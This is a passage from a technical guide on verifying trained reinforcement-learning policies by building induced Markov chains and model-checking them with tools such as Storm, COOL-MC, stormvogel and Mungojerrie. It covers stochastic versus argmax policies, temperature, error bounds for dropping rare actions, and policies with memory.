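The proof depends on the queue being empty at the end. Suppose the program runs out of memory after expanding only the start and the goal. The ledge then has a number but no row in the transition matrix. Treating it as safe gives a fall probability of 0, and treating it as a fall gives 0.2. The true value lies between these bounds, but the partial chain is not enough to determine it.

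### What the chain cannot answer

The built chain omits the detour, so its four states are not enough to compute that a robot in state 2 reaches the goal with probability 1 in the MDP. The check also does not cover an operator sometimes putting the robot down on the detour. Its result holds only for the given initial state and the disturbances in the model, and the policy may still behave badly in states it cannot reach under those conditions.

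One way to cover other starting states is to repeat the construction. COOL-MC's guide does this for Frozen Lake. The PRISM file has a constant for the player's starting square, and a single command goes through the values 0 to 15 and computes the probability of falling into the water for each. A custom construction loop needs less computation if it puts all the starting states into the queue at the beginning. The part of the chain it builds then contains every path from each starting state, and the proof applies to each starting state separately.

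Each chain also describes only one policy, so every retrained or edited network needs a new chain. If further training changes the robot's choice at the start from "short" to "long", the new policy enters state 2, which the old chain does not contain. If it changes "back" to "jump", the policy reaches no new states, but the old chain lacks the transitions for "jump".

The states in the chain may also depend on the property being checked, because construction can stop at states where the property is already decided. The procedure in Gross's platelet study skips states that are not relevant to the property. For the same policy, he reports 5,209 states when the property concerns running out of platelets and 5,115 when it concerns a full store.

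This shortcut is correct for the property being checked but can give wrong answers for others. Suppose the property is the robot's probability of ever stepping onto the ledge. Once the robot is there, the rest of the run doesn't matter, so the builder can give the ledge a self-loop and leave out the fall state. The resulting chain correctly gives 0.2. But someone who reuses the saved chain to compute the probability of a fall will get 0 instead of 1/9. Stormpy can build the model with or without a list of formulas to preserve. Any such list must include the formula for every property the chain will be used to check.

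### What the construction costs

For a chain with n states and m transitions, the program makes at most n network queries, computes m outcomes, and looks up each resulting state in its table. The work and memory both grow with n + m. The number of states in the full MDP affects neither, unless the policy reaches them all.

The saving comes from leaving out the states the policy never reaches and the transitions of actions it does not choose. The share from each varies by model. In the platelet model, the policy reaches about 0.3% of the MDP's states. In a collision-avoidance task that Gross, Jansen and their co-authors used, the policy reaches about 93%, and nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out transitions of other actions.

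This construction takes longer per state than an ordinary build because the neural network has to run before the program can continue. According to COOL-MC's guide, the tool takes more time than PRISM or Storm to build a model but uses less memory. The time per query matters even more when the policy is a large model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as the policy and has to query it for each reachable state, but otherwise uses the same kind of induced chain as the work on small networks.

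The program can reduce the number of separate queries to the network in two ways. First, it can skip the network in states where only one action is available. Each day in the platelet model has an ordering phase, in which the policy acts, and a demand phase, in which the only action is to draw the day's demand, so about half of all steps need no query. Second, the program can pass all the queued states to the network in one batch, because a memoryless policy's choice in one state doesn't depend on the other states. Batching can change the last digits of the outputs, though, so near ties between actions need the same care as before.

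### Storm's action mask and COOL-MC

Storm already has code that explores a PRISM model state by state. Its state generator takes a state, finds the commands whose guards hold, and computes their outcomes. Building an induced chain only requires making the generator skip the commands that the policy does not choose.

Storm's documentation describes an object for this purpose, called an action mask. It has a method named `query`, which the generator calls with the index of an action to find out whether to expand it. The method can read the current state from the generator, and it returns true or false. For Python users, the simplest form of mask wraps an ordinary function that takes the state's variable values and the action's index. The function for a neural policy is short:

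```
def allow(values, action_index):
    name = program.get_action_name(action_index)
    return name == choose(values)
```

In the robot's initial state, the generator calls the mask for "short", which returns true, and computes states 3 and 1. It then calls the mask for "long", which returns false, so it never generates state 2. On the ledge, the mask allows "back" but not "jump".

The generator makes one call per available action, so this function would run the network twice in each of these states. A platelet order can have up to 31 sizes, so the network might run 31 times to produce a single choice. The function should therefore store the last state and the action chosen there. The callback also receives only one state at a time, so it can't evaluate states in batches. For a large network, a separate loop like the one above can therefore be faster.

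COOL-MC, a tool by Gross, Jansen and their co-authors, connects to Storm through a model builder that uses callback functions to query the network and build the chain incrementally. The rest of the tool is a Python program around Storm and OpenAI Gym. An "agent" component wraps the trained policy and has the same interface in training and in checking. MLflow, a separate library, stores the trained policies and the results of each experiment.

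To check a policy, the user gives COOL-MC the identifier of a stored training run, a PRISM file, values for its constants, and a property:

```
python cool_mc.py --task=rl_model_checking
    --parent_run_id=<run> --project_name=Robot
    --prism_file_path=robot.prism
    --constant_definitions="slip=0.2" --prop="P=? [F \"fall\"]"
```

For this command, the robot's file would declare `slip` without a value. COOL-MC loads the policy, builds the chain through the callback and passes it to Storm, which computes the probability. That last step doesn't involve the network, so Storm doesn't need to support neural networks.

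An induced chain has no choices left, so, according to COOL-MC's guide, the minimum and maximum probabilities of a property must be equal. Comparing them is a useful test for mistakes. If they differ, the callback has let through more than one action in at least one state, for instance because two commands with the same name apply there. Equal values do not prove that every state has only one action, since an extra action may not affect the property being checked.

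### Other ways to obtain the chain

When the whole MDP fits into memory, one can build it normally and apply the policy afterwards. Model checkers often call a policy a scheduler, and Storm's function for this step is `apply_scheduler`. Volk and colleagues demonstrate it on Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They use Storm to compute the policy with the best chance of winning, then apply it to the MDP. Under this policy, the probability of picking all the cherries in time is 0.773, compared with 0.912 on the same stored MDP under a policy chosen only for picking the cherries.

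The main argument for building the full MDP is that it stays available for computing the best and worst values, for checking any number of other policies, and for examining states that a particular policy never enters. The robot's detour would remain in the model, along with its probability of reaching the goal. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* acknowledges that its MDP is small enough for PRISM or Storm to check directly, but still uses COOL-MC because the tool adds labels derived from the patients' clinical features.

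For a neural policy, the user has to run the network on every state of the MDP, including those the policy cannot reach, and translate the output into Storm's format. Storm represents a policy by a position in each state's list of choices, so "back" might be choice 0 on the ledge and "jump" choice 1. If a program uses the wrong order, it will apply a different policy without any error message. Matching the choices by name is safer. Stormpy's tutorial page *Markov decision processes (MDPs)* shows how to attach action names to choices.

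Another route is to write the chain to a file. The robot's chain is short enough to print in full as a PRISM model:

```
dtmc

module chain
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [] s=0  -> 0.8 : (s'=3) + 0.2 : (s'=1);
  [] s=1  -> 0.5 : (s'=0) + 0.5 : (s'=4);
  [] s>=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=3;
label "fall" = s=4;
```

Anyone with PRISM or Storm can check this file without the network, the training code or COOL-MC. The file is therefore a good record of exactly what somebody verified, and an easy way to compare two model checkers. It also stays usable after software updates, whereas a stored network may need an old version of its library.

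Shao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), used this approach during training. Every 10,000 training steps, a Python program wrote the current policy and its environment out as a Markov chain and called PRISM to compute how likely the policy was to complete its task. The policies were tables with one entry per state. One printed example has 120 commands, one for each combination of 40 positions and 3 stages of the task, but only 15 of these combinations are reachable from the initial state. PRISM leaves out the others when it builds the model, so the extra commands cause no problem at this size. For a policy with millions of possible states, the exporting program should first run the queue to find the reachable states, then write only those.

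For long chains, a plain list of transitions is more practical than PRISM commands, because the model checker doesn't have to evaluate guards. In PRISM's format for such lists, the robot's chain looks like this:

```
4 6
0 1 0.8
0 2 0.2
1 1 1
2 0 0.5
2 3 0.5
3 3 1
```

The first line of the transition file gives the number of states and transitions. Each later line gives a source and a target, using the new state numbers, and a probability. The labels go into a second file. The program should print probabilities with full precision, because if it shortens 1/3 to 0.333, a row with three such outcomes adds up to 0.999 instead of 1.

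Stormpy can also take the transitions directly from a Python program, without a file. Its matrix builder requires the entries in order of row, and of column within each row. The breadth-first queue expands the states in the order of their numbers, so it completes the rows in order and the program only has to sort the entries within each row. A depth-first search finishes the rows in a different order, so the program would have to store them until the search ends.

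If the environment exists as Python code that can list all outcomes of an action with their probabilities, there is no need for a PRISM file. Stormvogel, a Python library that works with Storm, explores a model from a function that returns the successors of a state. Placing the network inside this function produces the induced chain:

```
from stormvogel import bird, model

def delta(x):
    a = choose(x.s)
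    return [(p, bird.State(s=t)) for p, t in outcomes(x.s, a)]

def labels(x):
    return {3: ["goal"], 4: ["fall"]}.get(x.s, [])

chain = bird.build_bird(delta=delta, init=bird.State(s=0),
    labels=labels, modeltype=model.ModelType.DTMC)
```

Here `outcomes` is the robot's table of probabilities. Stormvogel maintains the queue and the table of known states, and it can convert the result for Storm. This removes the translation into PRISM, where many of the mismatches between simulator and model arise. However, most simulators return only one randomly drawn outcome, so somebody still has to rewrite the simulator's code to list every outcome.

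Stormvogel limits a model to 10,000 states by default, according to its documentation. Volk and colleagues had to raise the limit for the full Orchard game, which has about 22,500 states. The library's model class has functions that test whether the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and whether every state has an outgoing transition. Users can also build a chain by hand from states and transitions, so these tests are useful for a chain from any other program.

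PRISM has a comparable interface in Java. The user writes a class, called a model generator, that supplies the initial state and, for any state, the available choices with their probabilities and successors. PRISM then explores the states. If the class returns only the network's action as a choice, PRISM builds the induced chain. This suits projects that already use PRISM from Java, but most neural networks are built in Python, so the class has to call a second program or load the network in an exchange format.

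### COOL-MC, MoGym and Mungojerrie

With these approaches, users have to connect training and checking themselves. Three tools combine both in one program, but they differ in the inputs they accept and the kind of result they return.

COOL-MC's guide lists four learning methods: deep Q-learning, REINFORCE, tabular Q-learning, and hill climbing. The first two use neural networks. Gross's platelet study uses another method, proximal policy optimization. To add a network from elsewhere, the user writes a Python class with functions for loading the network and selecting an action, then registers the class with COOL-MC.

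MoGym takes models in JANI, an exchange format that many probabilistic model checkers can read. It assesses agents by sampling, without building the induced chain, so it can handle policies whose chains would not fit into memory. Stormpy can convert a PRISM model to JANI, so one can check a policy with COOL-MC and compare the result with samples from MoGym.

Mungojerrie is instead designed to test reward schemes for tasks stated in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "visit *a* again and again and never enter *c*". It learns a table of action values on a PRISM model and then computes the exact probability that the learned strategy fulfils the task. In an example from its documentation, the strategy fulfils the task with probability 0.5 after 5,000 training episodes and with probability 1 after 5,000 more.

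By default, Mungojerrie treats actions whose values lie within 1% of the best as equally good and chooses among them at random. The policy it checks can therefore differ from the argmax policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. If the robot's learned values for "back" and "jump" were 0.800 and 0.795, and Mungojerrie chose each with equal probability, the computed probability of a fall would be 0.126. The argmax policy would always go back and would fall with probability 0.111. The tolerance is adjustable.

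Mungojerrie has no built-in support for neural networks, but it can load a deterministic strategy from a table in a text file and reduce the model to a Markov chain before checking it. A user could fill this table with a network's choices, as long as the state names match exactly. Mungojerrie can also export the resulting chain in the PRISM language so that another model checker can confirm the answer.

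None of these programs is as settled as PRISM or Storm. The archive that Gross and his co-authors published in 2022 refers users to GitHub for the current version of COOL-MC, while the 2026 platelet study uses a separate branch in another repository, together with Storm 1.7.0. Published results may therefore come from different versions, and repeating one requires finding the exact branch. Mungojerrie's documentation lists compilers several years old, although Shao still ran the tool for comparison in the 2025 thesis.

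| | COOL-MC | MoGym | Mungojerrie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model format | PRISM language | JANI | part of the PRISM language |
| Policies | neural networks and tables | neural networks | tables, or a strategy from a file |
| Construction | only the states the policy reaches | none, simulates runs | whole model, then reduced to the strategy |
| Answer | computed by Storm | estimated from samples | computed by its own model checker |
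| Upkeep | used in 2026, several branches | introduced in 2022 | used in 2025, older compilers |

### Choosing a route

| Situation | Suitable route | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM model and neural policy, MDP too large to store | COOL-MC, or Storm with an action mask | slow construction, new chain for every policy |
| MDP fits into memory, several policies or a comparison with the best value | build the MDP once, apply each policy as a scheduler | network must run on every state |
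| Environment written in Python with known probabilities | stormvogel, or own loop with Stormpy's matrix builder | no PRISM file for other tools to read |
| Others should repeat the check without the network | write the chain as a PRISM model or a transition list | large files, fixed to one policy |
| Existing Java program around PRISM | PRISM's model generator | awkward connection to Python networks |
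| Table-based policy and a task in LTL | Mungojerrie | near-equal actions mixed by default |
| Induced chain too large to store | sampling, for example with MoGym | estimate instead of a computed value |

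## Policies that choose their actions at random

Many training methods, such as proximal policy optimization, produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. The network can run as a stochastic policy, which samples an action from these probabilities, or as an argmax policy, which always takes the most probable action. Model checking can give very different results for the Markov chains that these two policies induce, so the analyst should check the policy that will be deployed.

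Whether a trained policy still chooses its actions at random when deployed depends on the field. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, call it common practice to train a stochastic policy and then switch off its randomness for deployment, since random behaviour often fails the safety and traceability standards of driving or industrial control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists language modelling among the areas where stochastic policies remain central, partly because they allow controlled sampling.

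It would be convenient to check one version and deploy the other, and some theory addresses how much the two can differ. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses what happens when a policy is trained under constraints and its randomness is then switched off. The analysis assumes that the policy's objectives change only gradually as its parameters and actions change. Montenegro and colleagues make similar assumptions. These are plausible for a steering angle with a little noise added, but the robot can't move gradually from choosing the short route to choosing the detour, because there are no actions in between.

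### Weighting and merging the actions

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. To get from s to s′, the system first draws an action and then one of that action's outcomes. Adding up over the available actions gives

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) Tr(s, a, s′)

If one action has probability 1, the formula reduces to copying that action's row, as for a deterministic policy.

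Gross and Spieker build the chain in two stages. First, they start from the initial state and expand every action that has positive probability, keeping the actions separate, so the result is still an MDP. They then multiply the probability of each outcome by the probability of its action and merge the outcomes that lead to the same state. The first stage suits Storm's action mask, which can allow or forbid an action but can't weight it.

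A custom construction loop can do both at once. In the algorithm for building only reachable states, the lines that choose an action and add its outcomes become:

```
for each available action a with weight w = pi(a|s) > 0:
    for each outcome (p, t) of action a in state s with p > 0:
        if t is not in number:
            number[t] = size of number
            append t to queue
        row[number[t]] += w * p
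```

The network still needs only one query per state, because a single query returns the whole distribution.

Suppose the robot's network gives "short" 0.7 and "long" 0.3 at the start, and "back" 0.9 and "jump" 0.1 on the ledge. The merged chain is:

| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
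| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both actions on the ledge can end in a fall, so the probability of falling from the ledge in one step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. The robot can now reach all five states, and the chain has 10 transitions, compared with 11 in the MDP.

To find the probability of a fall, let x₀ be its value from the start and x₁ its value from the ledge. The detour never leads to a fall, so

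x₀ = 0.14 x₁

x₁ = 0.52 + 0.45 x₀

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x₀ = 0.0728 / 0.937, or about 0.0777. The argmax policy takes "short" and "back" and falls with probability 1/9, about 0.111. If the probability of falling must be at most 0.1, only the stochastic policy meets the requirement. An engineer who checks the stochastic policy and then switches off its randomness to make it safer will deploy a robot that violates the requirement.

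The argmax policy can also be safer than the stochastic one. If the network assigns probability 0.6 to "long" and 0.4 to "short" at the start, the argmax policy always takes the detour and never falls, while the stochastic policy falls with probability 0.043.

### Temperature and other details of the sampler

Most networks turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. For outputs z and a positive number T called the temperature,

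π(a|s) = exp(zₐ / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest output, and as T approaches 0 the policy approaches the argmax policy. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. If the robot's probabilities above belong to T = 1, changing the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | "short" at the start | "back" on the ledge | Probability of a fall |
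| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 (argmax) | 1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.75 | 0.070 |

This robot gets safer as its choices get more random, because the action it is most likely to choose at the start is the risky one. Temperature is therefore part of the policy, and changing it after model checking means a new Markov chain has to be built and checked.

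Random policies also need a rule for unavailable actions. Suppose the network gives "short" 0.5, "back" 0.45 and "jump" 0.05 on the ledge, where "short" is unavailable. Summing over only the available actions would give a row that adds up to 0.5 instead of 1. If the robot's software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, "back" gets 0.9 and "jump" 0.1, as before. If the software ignores "short" and the robot waits for the next draw, the eventual probability of a fall is still 0.0777, but a fall within a given number of steps becomes less likely. If the software replaces "short" with the first available action in alphabetical order, "back" gets 0.95 and the eventual probability of a fall is 0.0765.

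The formula also assumes that the policy draws its action afresh at every step. One of the training methods that Montenegro and colleagues study instead adds noise to the network's parameters once, at the beginning of a run, and keeps them until the run ends. Suppose the robot likewise drew its action for each state once, at the beginning of a run, independently and with the same probabilities as before. A robot that drew "short" would take it again after every return to the start. With probability 0.63 it would play "short" and "back" throughout, and with probability 0.07 "short" and "jump". Its probability of falling would be 0.63 × 1/9 + 0.07 × 0.14 = 0.0798. One can compute this by checking each deterministic policy separately and averaging the results, but the merged chain gives a different number.

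Merging also discards the information about which action the robot took. Expected rewards are still easy to compute. If a reward depends on the action, the state's reward in the chain is the average over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. To answer a question such as "how likely is the robot ever to jump?", the modeller has to add a variable that records the last action, because the merged chain no longer distinguishes a fall after "jump" from a fall after "back". The probability that the robot ever jumps is about 0.015.

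### The experiments of 2024

COOL-MC originally handled stochastic policies by following the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared this with their new method on three small games. They trained one network per game with proximal policy optimization, then computed each property for the argmax policy, the stochastic policy, and the whole MDP without a network.

In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles, and a collision ends the run. The games are simplified versions written in the PRISM language.

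| Property | Argmax: states | Argmax: result | Stochastic: states | Stochastic: result | Whole MDP: states | Whole MDP: result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway: reach the other side | 123 | 0.7 | 496 | 0.7 | 496 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: turn back after entering the road | 21 | 1.0 | 272 | 1.0 | 272 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 |
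| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1.0 |

The results for the whole MDP are the highest that any policy can produce. For Freeway, they show that some policy always gets the chicken across, so the trained network is far from the best possible. The network's average reward in training was 0.78 over 100 episodes. Each crossing earns 1, so its success rate was 78%, compared with the computed 70%. With 100 episodes the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so chance could explain much of this 8-point difference.

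In each row, the stochastic policy reaches as many states as the MDP contains, and only the number of transitions falls. In Avoidance, for example, there are 25³ = 15,625 states, one for every placement of the agent and two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. Away from the walls, the agent has four moves, and each can fail and leave it in place, so the MDP lists eight outcomes for the agent. Merging combines the four failures into one, leaving five outcomes. Over the whole model, this cuts the transitions from 1,529,185 to 892,165.

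The same arithmetic shows that the agent stays in one corner under the argmax policy in Avoidance. The chain has 625 (25²) states, enough for every placement of the obstacles but only one square for the agent. It has 8,698 transitions, exactly the number expected if the agent never leaves a corner and each obstacle moves one square in one of four directions, staying put when it hits a wall. Under the stochastic policy, the agent can move over the whole grid, but it collides just as often, to two decimal places.

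In the Crazy Climber results, the player never collides under the argmax policy but is certain to collide under the stochastic policy. Gross and Spieker cite this row as evidence that their method gives precise results where the argmax check does not. They don't explain why the difference is so large, but the likely reason is that the property has no time limit.

### How small probabilities add up

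Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of a fatal action at every step, and nothing else ends the run. The probability of surviving t steps is 0.999 to the power t, which gives the following probabilities of failure:

| Steps | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |
| no limit | 1 |

A softmax policy often gives a harmful action a small probability. With two actions at temperature 1, for example, the harmful action has a probability of about 0.0009 if its output is 7 below the other's. An argmax policy with the same outputs never takes that action, so the policy's probability of failure stays 0 over any number of steps.

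Many tasks end before the small chances of failure add up. If each step has a 0.001 chance of failure and a 0.05 chance of finishing the task safely, the policy eventually fails with probability 0.001 / 0.051, or about 0.02. This is why the robot's probability of falling is below 1. The chicken in Freeway is similar because each run ends when it gets across or a car hits it.

Crazy Climber apparently has no such safe ending, so failure eventually happens with probability 1, as it does in any finite chain where failure remains possible from every reachable state. If the chain has n states, each reachable state has a path to failure of at most n steps, and the least likely of these paths has some probability q > 0. Each block of n steps therefore brings failure with probability at least q, whatever happened before. The chance of surviving k blocks is at most (1 − q)^k, which shrinks to 0 as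 k grows.

This argument depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so all softmax policies on the same MDP produce the same set of transitions. If the 1.0 for Crazy Climber is exact, every softmax network would get it, including an untrained one, so the result doesn't measure how well this network plays. The sizes of the chains don't distinguish one network from another either. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) compared an ordinary Freeway policy with one computed by a quantum circuit. Both chains had 496 states and 2,080 transitions, although the chicken got across with probability 0.7 under one policy and 0.621 under the other.

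For a stochastic policy in a task without a safe ending, a property with a step limit is more informative than an unbounded one. The limit should match how long the system will run between resets. The expected number of steps until failure also distinguishes policies that fail rarely from those that fail often. It is 1,000 steps if the chance of failure per step is 0.001 and 100,000 if the chance is 0.00001, while the unbounded probability of failure is 1 in both cases.

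### Keeping only which actions are possible

The MDP from the first stage of Gross and Spieker's construction is useful in its own right. It corresponds to a permissive policy, which gives each state a set of allowed actions instead of a single action or a distribution:

τ(s) = {a : π(a|s) > 0}

The model checker then computes the property's minimum and maximum values over all ways of choosing from these sets. The stochastic policy is one of those ways, so the property's value under that policy lies between the minimum and maximum.

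Every action has positive probability for the robot, so the result is the whole MDP, where the fall probability ranges from 0 to 0.14. This range is much less precise than 0.0777, but it holds for any probabilities the network might assign. The robot therefore meets a requirement of at most 0.15 at every temperature and also as an argmax policy. The range also holds if the sampler's random numbers are biased or its probabilities drift over time.

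With softmax, however, the allowed set always contains every available action, so the range is the same for all networks and depends only on the environment. Permissive policies are more informative about a network when something else restricts the sets, as in the taxi example with the coarse fuel gauge. If only fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 share a reading, the policy is uncertain in few states. When Gross, Jansen and their co-authors let fewer levels share a reading, the minimum and maximum moved closer together.

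One could also restrict the sets by dropping every action below some probability, but the resulting range may miss the true value. Suppose the robot takes "short" with probability 0.99 at the start and "back" with probability 0.9 on the ledge. If we drop actions with probability below 0.2, only "short" and "back" remain, and the minimum and maximum probabilities of falling are both 0.111. The policy's true probability of falling is 0.113, because the robot sometimes jumps.

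### Cutting off rare actions

Dropping rare actions is still tempting, since it can greatly reduce the number of states. What the analyst needs is a limit on the error. Suppose that in every state the dropped actions have a total probability of at most δ, and that the construction redirects this probability to the remaining actions. For a property that depends only on the first t steps, the probability then changes by at most

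1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ ≤ tδ

To derive this, we run the original chain and the changed chain side by side from the same initial state. In each state, their rows agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability, so we can couple the random draws to make runs in the same state move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The runs therefore stay together for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Runs that have stayed together either both satisfy the property or both violate it, so their probabilities of satisfying it differ by at most the chance that the runs have separated. Each step adds at most δ to this chance, which gives the simpler limit tδ.

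A δ of at most 0.00001 is enough to keep the error below 0.001 over 100 steps. This limit applies to the total probability redirected in a state, and many small probabilities can together exceed it. In the platelet model, which has up to 31 order sizes, dropping 30 sizes that each have probability 0.0009 would redirect a total of 0.027.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for a more general case, in which the two chains may have different states as long as one can match them closely enough. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general, using an example with one state that never leads to failure and another that leads to it with probability δ at every step. After t steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, as in the fatal-action example above. Because this bound approaches 1 as t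 grows, it is useless for properties without a time limit.

The matching has to be strict. Suppose an analyst merges a long row of states into one group, where each state differs from its neighbour by at most δ but the two ends behave very differently. Bian and Abate show that the probability of reaching a target within two steps can then be wrong by 1, however small δ is. D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen use this looser grouping in *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, and their error bounds require more information about the Markov chain's structure.

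Nested PCTL formulas are another exception, because a small error can flip the inner comparison. With the probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, a robot on the ledge falls with probability 0.555. If we drop "jump" so that the robot always goes back, this becomes 0.538. The ledge is then a state from which a fall is at least 55% likely in the original chain but not in the changed one, so the probability of ever entering such a state drops from 0.14 to 0.075. The plain probability of a fall changes only from 0.0777 to 0.0753.

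For plain probabilities, the general limit is often much too pessimistic. Dropping "jump" moves only 0.05 of the probability in the ledge's row, because the two actions' outcomes partly overlap, and it changes no other row. Over four steps the limit is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, while the real change is about 0.0025. The limit is so much larger because it is calculated as if the robot were on the ledge at every step, when it is seldom there.

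The result is sharper if the dropped probability goes to an extra final state, often called a sink, instead of to the remaining actions. For the robot, the ledge's row becomes 0.45 to the start, 0.45 to the fall and 0.1 to the sink. From this chain, the model checker computes a probability of 0.0672 for a fall and 0.0149 for reaching the sink. Every run that avoids the sink is a run of the original policy with its original probability. The outcomes of the other runs under the original policy are unknown, but at worst they all end in a fall. The true probability of a fall, 0.0777, must therefore lie between 0.0672 and 0.0822. The upper bound shows that the robot meets a requirement of 0.1, and no time limit is needed.

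*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this construction to text generators, where the full chain would be enormous. A state is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens (words or symbols) the network can add next. Tokens with a probability below 0.5% go to a sink, as do texts whose accumulated probability has fallen below 0.0001. The construction stops after 20 tokens. The paper's theorem gives the same kind of interval as for the robot.

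One of the networks writes manufacturing plans. Trained on 15% of the data, it gets every plan in the test set right if it always picks the most probable token. When it samples at temperature 1 instead, an average of about 9% of the probability goes to the sink. Training on 70% of the data lowers this to 2.6%, so the average probability of a complete, well-formed plan is between 0.974 and 1.

When the property describes a failure, the relevant bound is the upper end of the interval. The same network's chains contain no plan with its steps in the wrong order, but this doesn't prove that the network never produces one, since such plans could be among the 2.6% that went to the sink.

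A higher temperature widens the interval because it pushes more tokens below the threshold. Spieker and colleagues measured the share of parts for which the network provably writes a correctly ordered plan with probability at least 0.9. For the networks trained on 30% and 70% of the data, this share was at least 97% at temperatures up to 1 and dropped sharply at 1.3. They attribute the drop to the probability lost below the threshold, so the plans themselves may have worsened less than the drop suggests.

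## Policies with memory and several policies acting together

The construction so far queries the network once for each model state and reuses the output whenever a run visits that state. This is correct only if the policy's choice, or its distribution over choices, depends on the current state alone. Many trained policies also use the last few camera frames, a clock, or an internal summary of everything observed since the run began.

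Suppose the robot always takes the short route and remembers whether it has been on the ledge before. It goes back on its first visit and jumps on its second. The ledge then has no single row in the transition matrix, because the next state depends on whether the robot has already been there. A checker that queries the policy only once at the ledge computes the wrong fall probability, either 0.111 or 0.14.

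### Making the memory part of the state

The remedy is to build the chain over pairs (s, n), where s is the model state and n is the content of the policy's memory. The pair contains everything that determines the next step, so each pair has a single distribution over next pairs. Only a few lines of the construction loop change:

```
(s, n) = remove the first pair from queue
a, n2  = choose(s, n)
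for each outcome (p, t) of action a in state s with p > 0:
    successor = (t, n2)
```

The robot's memory is one bit, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the robot leaves the ledge.

| State and bit | Action | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start, 0 | short | goal with 0.8, (ledge, 0) with 0.2 |
| ledge, 0 | back | (start, 1) with 0.5, fall with 0.5 |
| start, 1 | short | goal with 0.8, (ledge, 1) with 0.2 |
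| ledge, 1 | jump | goal with 0.3, fall with 0.7 |

From (start, 1) the robot falls with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability from the initial pair is therefore

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.114.

The loop reaches seven of the ten possible pairs, including two copies of the goal. The bit no longer matters once the run is over, so we can merge these two copies, which leaves six states. The labels depend only on s, so every copy of a state has the same labels.

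The result still lies within the range from 0 to 0.14 computed on the whole MDP, because the minimum and maximum reachability probabilities also hold for policies with memory.

In general, this kind of memory is a *finite-state controller*. It has a finite set N of memory nodes, an initial node, a function δ that gives a distribution over actions for each node and observation, and a function η that gives the next node. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, write the induced chain as follows, with z = O(s):

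P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = η(n′|n, z) Σₐ δ(a|n, z) Tr(s, a, s′)

The chain has at most |S| × |N| states, and with a single node the formula reduces to the one for a memoryless policy. The formula assumes that the memory update doesn't depend on the sampled action. If the memory records the policy's actions, η also depends on a and must go inside the sum.

In this formula the controller chooses its action using the old node and then updates the node, whereas a typical recurrent network updates its memory before choosing. If a programmer mixes up the two conventions for the robot, the bit is already 1 when the robot chooses on its first visit to the ledge, so it jumps at once and the checker reports 0.14.

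### Stacked frames and clocks

A network that reads its last k observations has a finite memory of the previous k − 1 observations. Three frames are enough for the robot's policy. On its first visit to the ledge, the robot has seen only the start before, while on the second the frames show ledge, start, ledge. Two frames are not enough, because they show start and ledge on both visits. At the beginning of a run there are fewer than k observations, and training programs fill the gap with zeros or with copies of the first frame, so the checker must fill it in the same way.

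If Z is the set of observations, the chain can have up to |S| × |Z|^(k−1) states, though most combinations never occur because each frame must be able to follow the one before it. If each state has at most d successors, there are at most |S| × d^(k−1) sequences of k states. In the Avoidance game, a stochastic policy gives each of the 15,625 states up to 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 successors, so the chain for a network that reads four frames could have up to 15,625 × 80³ = 8 billion states.

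Tracking time with a step counter, like the one for time limits, enlarges the chain only in proportion to the limit, while each additional frame can multiply its size by d again. A counter with two values is enough if the policy only distinguishes odd steps from even ones.

If the memory follows such a simple rule, the modeller can also add it to the PRISM file as another variable. The tool then treats the policy as memoryless, with one more input.

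### Why recurrent networks are harder

A recurrent network carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives the basic update as hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + W_h hₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the current observation, Wₓ, W_h and b are trained weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

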